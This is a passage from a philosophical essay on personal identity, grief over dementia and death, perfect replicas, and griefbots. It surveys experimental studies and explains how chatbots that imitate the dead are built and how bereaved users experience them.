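Starmans and Bloom seem to have the stronger argument. The difference between Bob's two changes shows that people aren't simply counting how many of his features have altered. But they could be judging whether he has become more or less like the person he was meant to be, rather than whether he still exists. Starmans and Bloom allow, though, that severe dementia may be different, and that people might think someone has ceased to exist while the body lives on. So their objection to the studies of moral change doesn't settle what Kate believes about Anna.

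Several researchers have tried to separate the two meanings by experiment. Lithuanian has one phrase, *tas pats*, for being one and the same, and another, *toks pats*, for being just alike. Everett and colleagues describe a study in which Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika used these phrases to make clear which meaning they intended. Lithuanian speakers were then more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. This suggests that earlier experiments overstated the importance of memory to numerical identity, just as Starmans and Bloom think later ones overstated the importance of morality. In 2022 Madeleine Finlay and Starmans argued in *Not the same same* that studies presented as being about numerical identity had measured similarity instead.

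Schwenkler and colleagues found that people counted one Phineas even when they hesitated to call him "the same person". They also asked about his past. Participants mostly agreed that the man who left hospital had been born in Brooklyn, although the story said only that Phineas grew up there. They agreed even more strongly that *he* had once been kind and that the accident had made him cruel. The answers were much the same whether he had changed for better or worse. They suggest that participants did not see him as a newly created person, who would have had no life before the accident.

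De Freitas and colleagues could reply that a birthplace, like a passport, belongs to the body. That reply is less convincing for having once been kind, which is a fact about the character that has supposedly been replaced. But the statement about kindness used "he" for the man both before and after the accident, which may have made people more likely to agree with it.

Everett and colleagues looked at obligation instead. We owe things to our mothers that we don't owe to strangers, so if people really think that someone has been replaced, they should feel less obliged to whoever is there now. Participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped a loved one's brain with a stranger's. Depending on the version of the story, both patients were then mentally unchanged, had lost all their memories, or had lost their moral conscience. There was only enough medicine to save one of them.

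In this first study, with 290 people, 18% said neither patient was their loved one when the patients' minds were unchanged. This rose to 32% when both had lost their memories and 40% when both had lost their conscience. The share who would save neither was 7%, 5% and 23% in the same three cases. At first sight this suggests that people thought a loved one without a conscience had been replaced.

In the second study, 288 people were asked which patient they would take home and look after. This time 26%, 31% and 33% said that neither patient was their loved one, differences that could be due to chance. People felt less duty to care for the patient with their loved one's brain if that patient had lost either memories or conscience, but it made no difference which. Everett and colleagues had registered the second study's plan in advance, and they say they don't know why it didn't reproduce the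 first study's main result.

Even a consistent result would have been hard to interpret, because we can owe someone less than before even if they are still the same person. A woman may leave a husband who has become violent without thinking that he is someone else. In the story, the patients without a conscience don't react when the scientist threatens to torture people they used to love. People may refuse to save such a patient out of fear or disgust, whether or not they think he is still the same person.

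Everett and colleagues also doubt that we can fully separate identity from similarity, since Parfit's connectedness has elements of both. But Parfit separates identity from connectedness. If Kate feels less obliged to her mother as the connections weaken, she may be responding to what matters to her in their relationship while still knowing that this is her mother.

The most consistent result in these two experiments was a preference for the patient with the loved one's brain. Around 60% chose this patient even when all the memories had gone, while at most 10% chose the patient with the loved one's body and the stranger's brain. This is evidence against the view that most people are animalists, and it doesn't fit a pure memory view either. It fits McMahan's embodied mind account best, though people may have assumed that a brain keeps some of its owner's personality when the memories are erased.

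### What would settle it

In most of these experiments, strangers answered questions about imaginary people. In the large survey, real relatives said whether the patient was "the same person underneath", which is ambiguous in the way Starmans and Bloom criticize. The survey didn't measure grief, and the grief questionnaires don't cover whether the person is still there. In a better study, researchers would ask the same families both kinds of question, from soon after the diagnosis until a year or two after the death.

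At each visit the researchers could ask Kate whether the woman in the bed is her mother, whether there is anyone there for whom the day can go well or badly, and whether her mother would be in pain if the woman had toothache tonight. If Kate says yes to all three and also says that she lost her mother years ago, she must mean that she has lost their conversations, her mother's character, or the future they had planned. If she says that the woman isn't her mother and means it, she should see the toothache as a stranger's. A separate score for longing would measure how much she misses her mother, even if lack of sleep affects her total score.

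Families of people with ALS would make a useful comparison. They face heavy caregiving and the patient's early death, but the patient's mind is often largely intact. If they long for the patient as much as the families of people with dementia do, pre-death grief doesn't require the loss of a mind, and the approaching death or the shrinking future may be enough. If their longing is much weaker, that would be good evidence that the families of people with dementia miss the patient's mind. Researchers would also need to compare relatives of patients who have lost their kindness but kept their memories with relatives of patients who have lost their memories but kept their kindness, to see which group grieves more and which is more likely to say that nobody is left.

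The hardest test for the mind-based claim would come from families who are confident, on good medical evidence, that a patient will never again be aware of anything. If they still grieve at the death as they would for someone who had been awake the day before, researchers would have to ask what they are grieving for. Answers about losing hope or missing their Sunday visits would be compatible with the claim. Their answers would seriously weaken it only if many relatives said that they had known the mind was gone and that the person had died only when the body did.

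## Would a perfect copy end the loss?

A perfect copy would bring back a person's mind without her original body, the reverse of dementia, which takes away the mind and leaves the body. Imagine that a scanner recorded every cell of Anna's body on the evening before the car crash, when she was well. A week after the funeral, a machine uses the recording to build an exact replica out of new matter. The replica walks into Kate's kitchen and complains about the tea. She remembers the storm on the ferry, and she still hopes to see her grandson finish school. A cloned baby would have had none of Anna's habits, memories or hopes. Kate knows about the crash, the scanner and the machine.

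If beliefs, memories and hopes are all that matter, Kate now has almost nothing to grieve for, because the replica has all of Anna's except those she formed on her last day.

Whether the replica ends the loss can't depend just on whether Kate feels better. If nobody had told her about the crash and the replica had come home in Anna's coat, Kate would not have grieved. But a mother whose son has died abroad doesn't grieve until she hears the news, even though she has already lost him. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* describes full compensation as cancelling a loss, so that we are as well off in every relevant respect as we were before it. A new copy of a lost book often does this. Could the replica do it for Kate?

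### Mary Smith steps out of the machine

Parfit thought that a perfect copy could end the loss. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a community in which everyone over thirty uses a machine called the Scanning Replicator once a year. It destroys the user's brain and body and produces a replica with the same memories and character and a healthier body. He imagines moving there and falling in love with Mary Smith, who then uses the machine. He says that he would love her replica and ought to, in the sense that love requires it "on the best conception of the best kind of love", not that he has a moral duty. The replica is fully continuous with Mary psychologically and has a body exactly like hers. Parfit thinks he could only fail to love her for a bad reason, such as believing that identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity.

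Grau (2010) points out in *Love and History* that Parfit's immediate aim is to defend loving people who live in this unusual way. But Parfit also holds that psychological continuity with any cause is what matters, which commits him to the same view of Kate's replica. He can grant that Kate would naturally prefer the original, but he can't give that preference much rational weight.

Bernard Williams worried that loving someone as a type would lack much of what we mean by loving a person. If a machine could turn out many Mary Smiths, "Mary Smith" would name a type, as *Tosca* names an opera, and each woman would be one example of it. Someone who loved one of them just because she was a Mary Smith would really love the type. He might want to be near some Mary Smith or other, as an opera lover will go to a poor *Tosca* rather than hear none, and he might start comparing them.

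Parfit agreed that loving a type would be very unlike ordinary love, in which shared history matters a great deal. But he denied that Mary's lover loves a type, because there is only one Mary at a time and each remembers falling in love with him. That answer seems fair when there is one replica at a time, but less so if the machine makes two on the same morning. When Parfit discussed the division of a person into Lefty and Righty, he argued that Anna's relation to Lefty can't become less valuable merely because Righty exists. By the same reasoning, if Mary's lover ought to love one replica, he ought to love both. Perhaps he could, as parents love a second child, but it would be harder to say that he loves Mary Smith and not the type.

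The case gets harder for Parfit if the original and the copy overlap. Suppose the scanner damages Anna's heart and leaves her three days to live. She is in bed upstairs, and the replica is in the kitchen. Most daughters would go upstairs, and most would be heartbroken when Anna died. But if the replica doesn't make up for Anna's death on the third day, it is hard to see how she could have made up for it if the scanner had killed Anna at once, since the replica is exactly the same in both cases.

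Parfit could say that Kate is under the same illusion as the traveller who fears the teletransporter. She may be, but then his theory has to explain why her grief is a mistake and why she makes it.

### Kelvin and the second Rheya

Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) gives a fuller picture of what living with a copy might be like. Kelvin, a psychologist, arrives at a research station above a planet covered by a strange ocean. His wife, Rheya, killed herself ten years earlier, and he still blames himself. The ocean sends him a woman who looks like Rheya and seems to have her memories. He tricks her into a rocket and launches it into space. A second copy arrives, and he comes to love her, or at least says that he does.

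This second Rheya can't bear to be away from Kelvin, recovers from terrible injuries, and has feet as soft as a newborn's. When he touches them, he knows she is not his wife. She later works this out herself and tells him she isn't the woman he once loved. He answers that the past no longer exists, but she does.

Tarkovsky and Soderbergh both filmed the story, and Grau has argued that Kelvin's self-absorption and his delusion that he has his wife back drive the films. Milligan (2013), in *The Duplication of Love’s Reasons*, accepts this reading of the films but argues that in the book Kelvin loves the copy without believing that she is his wife. Milligan explains how this is possible by sorting Kelvin's reasons for loving each woman. Some apply to both, such as her gentleness or her sense of humour. Others apply only to the dead wife, who was there when he was sad and came to love him through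 her own choices, whereas the copy had no choice about loving him. But the copy has a claim on him that his wife never had, because she is frightened and blameless, and his longing and guilt helped create her.

So Parfit could be right that we would love a replica, and even that we ought to, but that love need not be a continuation of the old one. Milligan also doubts that Kelvin could love the copy straight away. He thinks loving someone involves desires that depend on how that person is doing, and such desires take time to form and to fade. The copy can love Kelvin at first sight because she was made with those desires, but Kelvin has to get to know her, and he still loves his wife.

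Milligan's reasons apply less neatly to Kate than to Kelvin. He thinks it matters to Kelvin that a woman who might not have loved him did, whereas parents' love is unearned. Anna's love for Kate was unearned, just as the replica's would be, so the remaining difference is that Anna sat up with Kate when she had measles and the replica did not. A follower of Parfit will also say that Milligan assumes the point in dispute, because Kate needs time to get to know the replica only if the replica is somebody new.

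### Loving someone, and loving what she is like

The French philosopher Pascal thought that we never love people, only their qualities. His example is a man who loves a woman for her beauty and stops when smallpox destroys it, although she is still alive. The same applies to judgement and memory, which a person can also lose. If Pascal is right, Kate has no grounds for complaint, because the replica has every quality that Anna had.

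Pascal's opponents reply that what starts love needn't be what we love. A man may fall for a woman because of her laugh and still love her after a stroke has changed it. Robert Kraut's essay "Love De Re" (1986) explains how by comparing love with a proper name. He relies on Saul Kripke's account of names, which Kripke illustrated with a story about the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose that Gödel stole the proof of a famous theorem from a man called Schmidt, and that all you believe about Gödel is that he proved it. When you say "Gödel", you are still talking about Gödel, even though Schmidt is the one who fits your description, because your use of the name goes back to Gödel through other people's use of it.

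Kraut says that love can likewise begin with someone's qualities and then stay with that person, rather than move to someone else who fits the description equally well or better. On this view, if the replica has a different origin, it is not the person Kate loves, even though it perfectly fits her description of her mother. Kraut also says that "every love has its limits", and a wife may stop loving a husband who turns cruel. Still, his view explains why many carers go on loving a relative whose dementia has changed almost everything they first loved.

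Kraut describes one way of loving, but he doesn't show that it is reasonable. Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, tries to explain what kind of value an irreplaceable thing has. A child's crude drawing may have little merit, and the child's mother may have no use for it, but she would refuse a perfect copy because her child didn't draw it. She values the original for where it came from. Grau thinks that people who love each other are irreplaceable to each other because of their shared history, including what they have done together and to each other.

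To show that we do value people in this way, Grau imagines that a friend of yours is about to move to a planet exactly like Earth, where her life will go just as well. You will never hear from her again, but an exact duplicate will take over her job and her place in your life. Nobody dies, and you will still have a friend with every quality you liked, but most of us would feel that we had lost something. If you were the one being replaced and your friend didn't mind, you might wonder whether she had ever cared about you. Grau grants that a preference for one of two exactly similar people isn't wholly based on reasons, but he denies that this makes it irrational.

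In "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that Kate's reason for loving Anna is the relationship between them. Plenty of other women are as funny and kind as Anna, but none of them is Kate's mother. If the replica is somebody else, she has no such relationship with Kate yet, though they could begin one. This also explains why Kate needn't love a stranger who is nicer than Anna.

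David Velleman's answer in "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999) does not depend on history. He follows Kant in holding that each person has a special worth as a rational being, someone who can care about things for reasons, and he thinks that love is a vivid awareness of this worth in a particular person. The replica has this worth too, as does everyone else. Velleman argues that this does not make Anna replaceable, because comparing and exchanging people is not a proper way to respond to their worth, as it would be with a price. The replica deserves love for her own sake, and Anna's smile on the replica's face may make it easy for Kate to see that. Kate would then love both the replica and Anna, who is dead. This account seems less suited to Anna with advanced dementia, because Kate still loves her although she has mostly lost the ability to act for reasons.

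### Can a copy inherit the past?

These philosophers give Kate good reasons to refuse a substitute for her mother, but they haven't shown that the replica *is* a substitute. If the replica is Anna, then the mother who sat up with Kate through the measles has come home, and Kate isn't replacing anyone by accepting her.

Whether the replica is Anna depends on what can cause a person to continue. On the wide version of the psychological view, the replica has inherited Anna's past along with her memories, while on the narrow version she has only accurate quasi-memories of somebody else's nights. Even if Kate thought that neither was Anna, she might still feel closer to the replica than to an exact copy that atoms had formed by chance, whose apparent memories would not come from Anna.

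Love's concern for history can't settle which version is right. Grau gives the example of someone who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix owned. A new duplicate would not do, since Hendrix never touched it, but any guitar he owned would, because they all have the right sort of past. Two replicas built from the same scan would both descend from Anna in the same way. If descent from Anna were all that Kate cared about, either replica would do, and neither would be irreplaceable. If she cares about who was actually in the room when she had measles, we need to know who Anna is before we can say whether the replica qualifies. This is much like Butler's objection to Locke about memory.

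### Asking people about copies

In 2008 the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a "copying machine", two boxes with lights and dials that seemed to duplicate a toy through a conjuring trick. Children were less willing to accept a copy of the blanket or soft toy they slept with than a copy of another favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued an object more than its copy when they thought the original had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II.

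In 2012 Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Bloom used the copying-machine trick on a live hamster. Five- and six-year-olds were more likely to think that the second hamster had the first one's hidden bodily features than that it remembered what the first had seen. This makes it harder to interpret a child's refusal of a copied pet, because the child may think the machine leaves out memories and so be refusing an incomplete copy.

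Adults may have similar doubts. Grau and Pury (2013), in *Attitudes Towards Reference and Replaceability*, asked 162 people online to imagine exact duplicates replacing a pair of shoes, a beloved pet, a loved one, and an acquaintance such as a regular cashier. The copied people and animals would have all the original's memories and traits, and the originals would be painlessly destroyed. Participants rated how likely they would be to feel the same way about each duplicate, and how appropriate that would be, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Machery, Grau and Pury (2020), in *Love and Power*, later put the same questions to 715 people living in the United States. Both papers give the results separately for two groups of participants; combining the groups gives these averages:

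| What the duplicate replaces | Likely to feel the same (162 people) | Appropriate (162 people) | Likely to feel the same (715 people) | Appropriate (715 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loved one | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| A pet | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| An acquaintance | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Shoes | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

People evidently expect to resist a copy of someone they love, and they think this is appropriate. In the first study, participants rated a duplicate pair of shoes as slightly less acceptable when the original had been a gift from a friend, though the difference could have been due to chance.

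But the same people weren't convinced that the copy would love them back. Grau and Pury asked how likely the duplicate loved one was to feel the same way about *them*, and the average answer was 4.0 out of 7. People with more training in philosophy thought this more likely, perhaps because they are more used to accepting the terms of a strange story. Anyone who expects a duplicate husband to be a little cold has a reason to feel differently about him that is unrelated to numerical identity. People may also have recoiled from the killing in the story. And we can't tell from a low rating whether someone would grieve.

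The two groups came from a test of Kraut's comparison. Participants read Kripke's story, in which Gödel stole the theorem he is famous for, and said whom a speaker would be talking about if all they had heard about Gödel was that he proved it. In the first study, 96 people chose the thief, as Kripke would, and 66 chose the man who really proved the theorem. Those who agreed with Kripke thought it less likely than the others did that they would feel the same about a duplicate of a loved one (2.4 against 3.1), and less appropriate (2.5 against 3.3).

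When Vilius Dranseika and Renatas Berniūnas repeated the study with 387 people in Lithuania, they found a smaller difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance (p = .092). Machery and colleagues argued that this sample was too small to detect a weak effect. In their own larger sample, the difference in how likely people were to feel the same was clear but modest (2.5 against 2.9). Pooling the three studies, they estimated an effect of just under a quarter of a standard deviation. How people think about names and how they think about love therefore seem to be weakly linked, though two of the three researchers who confirmed the link had also made the original discovery. The link matters less here than the large gap between loved ones and shoes, which appeared in both samples.

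De Freitas and Rips (2024) asked about identity more directly in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*. Participants imagined scientists making a perfect copy of the participant's own body and brain, and then said who "is you": the original, the copy, both or neither. When the original was still alive and the story described the copy only from the outside, 87% chose the original and 13% chose both. Even when the scientists killed the original, only 11% chose the copy and 13% chose both. Other participants read what it was like to wake up as the copy, remembering having just been in the other body. Of these, 29% chose the copy and 32% chose both.

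Another of their experiments is closer to Kate's situation because it includes someone who loves the person copied. Derek steps into a "Quantum Teletransporter" at home and vanishes. The machine rebuilds him at both a friend's house and a relative's house, and that evening both men come back to his wife. When 138 people were asked which man was Derek, 62% said both were. Another 131 people were asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife, and 57% said both could. De Freitas and Rips take the lower figure to show that people become less willing to count two men as Derek when something practical depends on it. But the drop is small, and it seems more striking that over half of the second group treated both copies as her husband.

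People may have accepted Derek's copies and rejected their own because the two experiments described copying differently. In the first, participants read that scientists had made a copy and, in some versions, killed the original. In the other, they read that Derek had used a machine for travelling and that his friend was happy to see him. Williams also got opposite reactions to a single procedure by describing it in two ways. It may also have mattered that no original was left at the end of Derek's story to compete with the copies. Nobody asked the participants whether Derek's wife had lost her husband, though their answers would tell us most about Kate.

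### If Kate says no

Suppose Kate is sure that the copy of her mother, Anna, is exact, including her memories and affection. Kate welcomes the copy and finds her a room, but tells her, "You're just like her, and my mother is dead." Kate isn't missing any of Anna's qualities, because the copy has them all. So she must be attached to a particular individual.

Kate's answer doesn't show what kind of individual Anna was, so it doesn't help us choose between mind and body. Animalists, McMahan and psychological theorists who accept the narrow version can all agree with Kate, though they disagree about whether Kate has lost an organism, a brain or a mind. A believer in souls can agree too, unless Anna's soul has moved to the replica.

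Kate's grief does count against the idea that a person is a pattern, which could survive in any good copy as a poem survives in any accurate printing. It also counts, a little less directly, against the wide version of the psychological view. Defenders of either view can insist that Kate is mistaken about who is in her kitchen, but they can't then cite her grief as evidence that a person is nothing more than her beliefs, memories and hopes. The replica hopes that the boy will finish school, just as Anna did. If Kate still thinks that Anna's hope ended in the crash, she is counting the replica's hope as a second one, as she would if the man next door hoped for the same thing.

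If Kate says yes instead, we need to know what she is agreeing to. She might think her mother has come back. Or she might still think her mother is dead, and be glad of the company of someone who loves her and remembers her childhood. One way to find out is to ask whether she would mind if a fresh copy took the replica's place next month.

Her answer might also depend on what she was used to. In Parfit's imagined community, people grow up seeing their parents step out of the Replicator every year, and a daughter who held a funeral each time would puzzle her neighbours. The neighbours might have learned to see the truth about persons, as Parfit would say, or just not to notice a death. Everyone questioned in these studies has lived in a world without such machines, so we can't tell from their reluctance which is right.

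## What records, chatbots and preserved brains could keep of a person

Anna could leave behind anything from a tube of blood to a preserved brain, which some people hope engineers will one day copy into a computer. Each would keep some information about her, but nobody can build the replica that walked into Kate's kitchen. If Kate wants something that can reply to her, the missing information has to come from another source.

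| Record of Anna | What it keeps | What has to be inferred or invented | Which psychological connections survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sample | Her genome | Everything she learned | None |
| Letters and recordings | Some of what she wrote and said | What she meant and what she left out | None in the record, though readers may take up her beliefs and hopes |
| Griefbot | A selection of her words, and patterns in them | Nearly every new sentence | Disputed, and few at best |
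| Preserved brain | Fine structure and many molecules, if the preservation went well | How the living brain worked | None active, though the basis for many may remain |
| Whole brain emulation (not yet possible) | Whatever the scan captured | Whatever the scan missed | Perhaps nearly all, if any reliable cause of continuity will do |

### A blood sample and a box of letters

A human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds. Each letter takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 750 megabytes. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. Recording even one bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, some 17,000 times as much. The genome guides the growth of a brain, but it is too small to hold a record of the connections that Anna's brain ended up with. Chemical tags on the DNA in her blood might show that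 she used to smoke, but they wouldn't show that she hoped to give up.

Letters tell Kate much more, but they are a small sample. Suppose Anna wrote Kate 600 words a week for forty years, about 1.25 million words in all. In 2007, Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated from recordings of nearly 400 students that people speak about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, Anna would have spoken about 234 million words over those forty years. Her letters would amount to about half a percent of that, and she wrote them for her daughter to read.

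People also leave records that they didn't write for anyone else to read. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes a project by the Berlin artists' group Laokoon, which obtained five years of an anonymous woman's Google searches and used them to make a film in which an actress re-enacted her life. The woman found the film strikingly accurate in places, even about how she had felt, though the artists had inferred her feelings and had no memory of having them. She ended her meeting with the actress when she could no longer separate her own memories from the film.

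A recording adds Anna's laugh and the way she paused before bad news. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that prerecorded answers and retrieved excerpts can easily be traced to what the person supplied, whereas freely generated speech may have no visible source. If Kate plays a video of her mother talking about the ferry, she knows that Anna said those words, but she can't assume that Anna ever said what a griefbot generates.

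### How a griefbot is made

The company that Kate pays would start with a general language model that engineers have already trained on a vast amount of text, none of which needs to have come from Anna. The model splits text into words or parts of words, turns these into lists of numbers, and calculates how likely each possible next piece is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The simplest way to have a chatbot imitate Anna is to put a written description of her at the start of every conversation. It might say that she was a retired chemistry teacher with a dry sense of humour who called her daughter "chicken". The model then continues the conversation as such a person plausibly would.

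A second method, retrieval, uses the letters themselves. The company cuts them into passages and stores a list of numbers for each, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects. When Kate asks about the ferry, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those for her question and adds them to the model's instructions. If Anna described the storm in a letter, the answer can draw on her account. If she didn't, the software may retrieve a letter about a train journey, and the model may still produce a confident story about a ferry.

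Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The company trains it further on Anna's letters, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the words she wrote more probable. Suppose Anna constantly wrote "a bit of a pickle", but the general model gives "pickle" only a 2% chance of following "a bit of a". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word she wrote, here −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. If fine-tuning raises the chance to 40%, the error falls to about 0.9. The model now sounds more like Anna, but this measure doesn't depend on whether what she wrote was true.

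Companies can combine these methods and add a voice. A separate program learns the sound of Anna's speech from recordings and can then read any text in her voice, including text she would have hated. In 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, who had been killed in a road-rage incident, address the man who shot him. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) notes that the family wanted him to speak for himself. His sister wrote the script, including its words of forgiveness, from her own idea of what he would have said, which may have been exactly right.

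### Why imitating someone isn't inheriting her memories

Fine-tuning can produce a very good imitation. Karpus and Strasser recount an experiment in which researchers, including Strasser, trained the language model GPT-3 on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts found it difficult to pick out Dennett's own answers to philosophical questions, and people outside philosophy did no better than chance. Dennett had agreed to the project and was alive at the time, so the program was evidently not a second Dennett. The researchers deleted it after his death, as they had promised him.

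Suppose one of Anna's letters describes the storm and how she was sick in her hat. The griefbot can retell the story, and a causal chain runs from the storm to Anna's memory, to the letter, to the bot. That chain isn't enough for the bot to remember the storm. Kate's own picture of the storm also goes back to what Anna told her, and that doesn't make it a memory of the storm. If Kate asked what colour the hat was, Anna might still picture it or might have forgotten, but the griefbot could only use what Anna wrote or make something up.

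Intentions raise a similar difficulty, because Anna's decision to write to her grandson helped cause her to write. A griefbot can produce the sentence "I'll write to him in April" and then never write. An engineer could connect it to an email account so that a letter arrives on time. That would carry out Anna's wish, as an executor carries out a will, but we don't think an executor inherits the dead person's intentions.

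A fine-tuned model arguably has lasting tendencies that Anna caused, such as defending staying on at school. If such tendencies count as beliefs, and continuity can have any cause, some of her beliefs may have survived. But there would still be too few of them. Even on a generous estimate, her letters would supply only 200 of the 500 connections that counted as strong in the earlier illustration, and most of what shapes the griefbot's answers comes from other people's writing.

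### Does the relationship go on?

YOV, a company that sells griefbots, advertises that "you never have to say goodbye". Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025) argue in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* that this is false, taken literally. Because the griefbot isn't Anna, a relationship with it can't continue Kate's relationship with Anna.

To support the first premise, they imagine that a mother called Tara gives birth to identical twins and wrongly believes that one has died. She takes the other home, and a week later someone secretly swaps them. Tara notices nothing, but her relationship with the second baby is a new one. They conclude that a relationship between two people ends when one of them is replaced, however smoothly.

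To support the second premise, they point out that people often make such chatbots while the person is still alive. The journalist David Kushner made one of his 92-year-old mother to prepare for her death. If the bot and the mother were the same individual, one person would exist twice at once. It would be odd to say that the bot becomes her when she dies, since the program need not change at all. But Nozick and Parfit already accept something like this, because on their accounts identity can depend on whether a rival candidate exists.

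A griefbot has no physical continuity with Anna's body or brain. Campbell and his coauthors argue that it has no psychological continuity with her either, because fluent text from a language model isn't good evidence that the model has beliefs or desires. Some philosophers dispute this claim about language models. But even if a model does have beliefs, they need not be Anna's, so Kate's griefbot could still fail to be her mother.

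Campbell, Liu and Nyholm accept that a griefbot can support the bond that Kate still has with her dead mother, as visiting the grave can, but they doubt that a relationship with one can be as good in itself as a loving relationship with a living person. They imagine that May has a friend, Jay, who behaves perfectly but has no experiences at all. He can't care about her or leave her, and when she asks about his day he makes something up. Most of us would prefer a friend who has experiences, even one who is sometimes busy. They admit, though, that some human relationships are so bad that a chatbot would be no worse.

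Samuel Iglesias and colleagues consider the person who is copied in their 2024 paper on "digital doppelgängers" and lifespan extension. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, a 2024 commentary by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, draws on that paper and shares four of its authors. A digital duplicate almost certainly can't reproduce someone's "seat of consciousness", so it can't give Anna more life to experience. But some of what people want doesn't require them to be there. A duplicate might finish the letter of advice that a dead mother meant her child to read at eighteen, though it can't let her hear the child play the piano. If Anna hopes that her grandson will finish school, a chatbot tutor could help him do it, but no chatbot can let her watch him collect the certificate.

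Karpus and Strasser are more willing to say that something of the person continues. They take Parfit's idea that connectedness has degrees and propose that a "sliver" of someone's personhood may extend to a digital replica, even when far too little extends for the person herself to survive. They leave open whether psychological connections require consciousness, and so whether a sliver could extend to a replica with no experiences. Even if consciousness is required, the replica could still pass a sliver on to somebody else. Kate might come to share one of Anna's beliefs because a chatbot explained it well, and a conscious person would then hold that belief again.

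They accept that a book can do this too, so readers of *Reasons and Persons* may carry slivers of Parfit. That seems true if a sliver is just a belief that one person sincerely adopts from another. But that definition makes slivers so common that they can't be what a mourner misses. Kate, for example, had dozens of her mother's opinions long before the funeral.

### Filling the gap

In *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, Adam Buben (2025) worries more about how mourners use a griefbot than about what it is. He distinguishes recollection, which keeps us aware of what we have lost, from replacement, which covers the loss by giving the dead person's role to something else. He compares replacement with dating again very soon after a spouse's death. Wanting company is not wrong, but such haste suggests that the mourner valued the spouse mainly for company. Patrick Stokes shares the worry and adds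 that we wrong the dead if we treat them merely as a means to our own ends.

Nora Freya Lindemann finds the worry unconvincing because mourners won't forget that the person has died. Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler take it more seriously but don't think it urgent. Kate knows that she has a life to talk about and the griefbot doesn't. Krueger and Osler think users are engaged in make-believe, much like people who imagine a conversation with someone they have lost.

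Buben replies to Lindemann that a griefbot can replace a dead person without the user being mistaken about who is dead. Kate could know that her mother is dead and still go to the griefbot whenever she wants praise, so that she has less occasion to miss her mother, who used to give it. The reply is fair, and it shows that a griefbot could reduce grief without undoing any part of the loss, because it might only make the loss harder to notice. It doesn't show that Kate does wrong, since people also fill such gaps by phoning an aunt.

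### What users have reported

The studies of users are small. For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues recruited 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50 for one session each. Participants typed messages to two versions of a dead relative or friend, one that wrote as the person and one that wrote about the person. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited its replies, which took over a minute to arrive. The model worked only from descriptions that participants had supplied, with no letters.

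Most participants were positive, and several preferred the version written in the first person. One man said it felt as though he was really talking to his grandfather. Tone mattered more than facts. Another man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. One woman found the third-person version more like her grandmother, who used to lecture rather than converse. Participants often ignored the difference between the versions, for example by calling the chatbot "Grandpa" just after it had introduced itself as his representative.

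GPT-4 had about a paragraph of information on each of these people. Some of its replies still moved those who had loved them, because the mourners brought their own memories. This is a reason not to judge what a griefbot has kept of a person by how much it feels like them.

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used such chatbots for one month to two years. Most reported some relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that talking to the chatbot felt like being forgiven, though "I know it is not real".

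Chatbots could also change how users remembered the dead. One user corrected the chatbot when it didn't sound like her father and said she would gradually forget his stern side, because she didn't want him "to become like that". Another showed her chatbot an old photograph, and it produced a story about a windy day when she had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the program had invented it. If it was invented, she risked keeping a false memory of her grandmother. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a similar concern among some users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented or imitated characters. They feared that a chatbot might overwrite what they really remember, though one user thought talking to a chatbot was little different from talking at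 a grave.

Christi Angel, who used Project December to simulate her dead partner, was distressed when the chatbot generated text saying he was in hell. People can also lose such a chatbot when a company fails or they can't pay, which some researchers call a second loss. Shi and DiFranzo audited 93 memorial and related services and found little public information about deleting or exporting material for 77 of them.

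This evidence doesn't show whether griefbots help people recover. Both interview studies used volunteers who were willing to talk to such a program, neither had a comparison group, and people who tried one and hated it are unlikely to have used it for a month. Li and Lan say that the long-term clinical effects remain unclear. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* describes supervised use as promising, for instance in exercises where a patient already addresses an empty chair, but finds too little evidence that it is safe or effective. *Mental Health Professionals’ Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children*, which concerns children losing a parent to cancer, also describes the psychological effects as untested.

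The people to whom the effects of griefbots matter most may be the hardest to study. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* cites estimates that about 10% of people develop prolonged grief disorder after a natural death and 49% after an unnatural one, such as a suicide. A useful trial would randomly assign bereaved people to a griefbot, an equally attentive chatbot that imitates nobody, or ordinary support, and follow them for a year or more. If the two chatbots helped equally, the comfort would come from having something to talk to. If only the griefbot helped, its likeness to the dead person would matter, but we couldn't conclude that the person had come back.

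### What a preserved brain might hold

If lasting memories are stored in the brain's physical structure, Anna's brain contains far more than her letters do. The usual version of this hypothesis is that learning changes which neurons connect and how strongly, and that these changes remain when the neurons stop firing. So while Anna is thinking about supper, her brain may have no activity that represents the ferry, but it still has the connections that let her remember it.

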